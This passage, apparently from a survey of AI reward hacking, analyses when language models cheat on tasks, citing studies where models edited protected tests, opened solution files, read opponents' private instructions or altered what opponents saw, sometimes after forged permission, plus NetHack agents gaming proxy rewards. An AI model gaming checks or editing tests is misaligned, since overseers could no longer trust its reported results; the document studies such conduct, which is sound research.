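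Repeated failure may itself also make cheating more likely. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies a pattern of neural activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with desperation. In a coding task with an impossible time limit, this activity rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a shortcut and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more on similar tasks, and strengthening a pattern associated with calm made it cheat less. This is evidence that the desperation pattern helps cause cheating, though it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

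In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, however, pressure in the instructions had little effect. Some prompts told models that they would be replaced if they lost, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under greater pressure. In one published record of a two-guess Wordle game, the model opened the solution file before making any guess, so failure can't have prompted the hack. Forbidding hacks reduced the hack rate of all five models, though not to zero. In the simple model, such an instruction makes the shortcut less attractive.

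### When honest success is impossible

The programming tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so $p$ is zero for all of them. In the simple model, making the original task harder therefore cannot increase cheating, and could reduce it if the shortcut also becomes harder.

Zhong and colleagues found that, in tasks based on real software repairs, models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. They suggest that a model may need to understand the code even to cheat, which takes longer in a complicated project. A general rule that harder tasks cause more cheating would be wrong here, because it doesn't distinguish the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of the shortcut.

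The chance of honest success also leaves much of the variation in cheating unexplained. When a single test contradicted the instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs but only 2.9 percent of a set of shorter programming problems, even though honest success was impossible on both. The shorter problems came with fewer tools and different instructions, and the earlier comparison of loose and strict instructions showed that wording alone can make a large difference.

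A system can also stop or ask for help. If doing so is worth $s$ to the system, it cheats only when $q - c$ is greater than both $p - k$ and $s$, so an impossible task need not lead to cheating. Zhong and colleagues sharply reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 by giving them the option of asking for human help, which may have worked by raising $s$.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of these impossible repairs to newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The instructions prohibited changes to the tests, and the models could stop, refuse or refer the problem to a person. Some runs also included a message about another agent that had edited the tests and had or had not been punished. Others included a forged message giving the model permission to edit the tests.

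Models edited the tests in 3 of the 52 valid runs with forged permission, and in none of the 150 valid runs where nobody claimed to give permission. In another 40 runs, on five longer tasks that would take a person more than an hour, models edited the tests once.

These results show that having no chance of honest success isn't enough to make a model break an explicit rule. They don't prove that newer models have stopped cheating, because Zhang counted only edits to the protected tests, while Zhong and colleagues counted any way of passing them. Zhang's prompts also revealed the contradiction at the start, so the models didn't have to discover it through failed attempts.

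The tools may have mattered too. With forged permission and tools that made editing awkward, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously considered changing the tests in one of seven runs and never did it. With a full set of tools, it considered this in five of seven runs and did it in two. The full set also gave the model other abilities, so easier editing may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Different models take different shortcuts

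*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also compared 12 models on 21 games. The two-player games had their own shortcuts, which let a model read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The table shows the share of runs in which selected models used each type of shortcut.

| Model | Solution file | Bug in the code | Reading the opponent's instructions | Altering what the opponent sees |
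|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

No single number describes how willing a model is to cheat. A test that used only the solution file would make GPT-5.4 look perfectly honest, although it exploited bugs in more than a quarter of its runs. Gemini was the least likely of the 12 models to exploit bugs but the most likely to alter what its opponent saw.

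Across the 12 models, better players hacked slightly more. The average hack rate has a correlation of 0.33 with the share of games won without hacking, but only 0.08 when Gemma 4, the weakest player, is excluded. If models differed mainly in their chance of an honest win, the weaker players should have hacked more. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that hacks mainly in hard games will have an easier set of honest games. Still, the simple model seems more useful for predicting how one system's behaviour changes with difficulty than for ranking different systems.

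*BAITBENCH* (2026) found that reward hacking varied similarly across the shortcuts planted in its machine-learning tasks. Overall, 57.1 percent of judgements classified the submitted solution as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent for one type of task and 16.3 percent for another, whose data contained no useful signal.

That lowest rate depends partly on how hacking is defined. Agents often looked at the answers in the no-signal task, but the judges only counted this as hacking if it influenced the final solution. Hacking also fell as the datasets got larger, another case where a bigger task didn't mean more cheating. For reasons like these, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing any hack rate with a description of what counts as an exploit and what opportunity the model had to find one.

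### When winning is too rare to reward

Difficulty also affects the people who design rewards. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the player must descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and escape with it. A program can easily detect a win, so designers can reward exactly what they want. But wins are rare, even for humans. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that only about 0.96 percent of games played in one month on a public server for human players ended in a win.

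Suppose an untrained agent won one game in a million, which is probably far too optimistic, and each game lasted 10,000 steps. On average, it would need ten billion steps to receive its first reward. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues trained their agents for one billion steps in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020).

Küttler and colleagues recommended using the game's score as the reward for the time being. The score rises as the player goes deeper, kills monsters and collects gold, so an agent gets feedback long before it can win. They knew the score was a proxy. They warned that maximising it probably wouldn't be enough to win the game, and noted that experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Unlike the reward shaping discussed earlier, rewarding the score can change which policy is best.

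A 2021 public competition in the video game NetHack ranked agents by number of wins, then by median score. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that no agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. This encouraged entrants to improve their weakest characters. Some agents stayed on the top levels, which protected these characters from dangerous monsters, but many then probably starved because they had explored too little to find food. The best agent had a median score of 5,300, while human games that end in a win average 6.98 million.

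Dharna and colleagues present this as a case of agents that learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters for points. But the three best entries were programs written by hand. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) explains that the winner, AutoAscend, was programmed to stay on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descend quickly. This may also have been sensible preparation for the deeper levels. None of the agents could have won anyway, so their poor progress was at least partly due to limited capability.

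Another NetHack experiment is a clearer example of specification gaming. The task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and earlier methods had often failed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that appeared to succeed in 40 percent of games, helped by a reward based on a language model's judgements of progress. The agent actually stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed appearance at random, and the environment recorded a success when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. This let the agent avoid the several dangerous levels it would have had to cross to reach the real Oracle.

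Researchers have since looked for better proxies. Besides the score, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports a measure based on how often human players go on to win after reaching a given dungeon or experience level. This is closer to the real goal, but it is reliable only if the agent reached that level the way people do. An agent trained to maximise it might rush to a deep level without the equipment to survive there, and the measure would overstate its chances of winning.

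Designers of Go programs don't need a proxy reward, even though the game tree is enormous. When a program plays against a copy of itself, one side always wins, so every game provides the exact reward, however badly both sides play. In NetHack, a beginner almost never receives the exact reward. The pressure to use a proxy therefore depends on how often the current agent achieves the intended goal, not on the number of possible games. Hard search can lead to alignment failure in this way, but what matters is how hard it is to obtain the intended reward, not how hard it is to raise the NetHack score.
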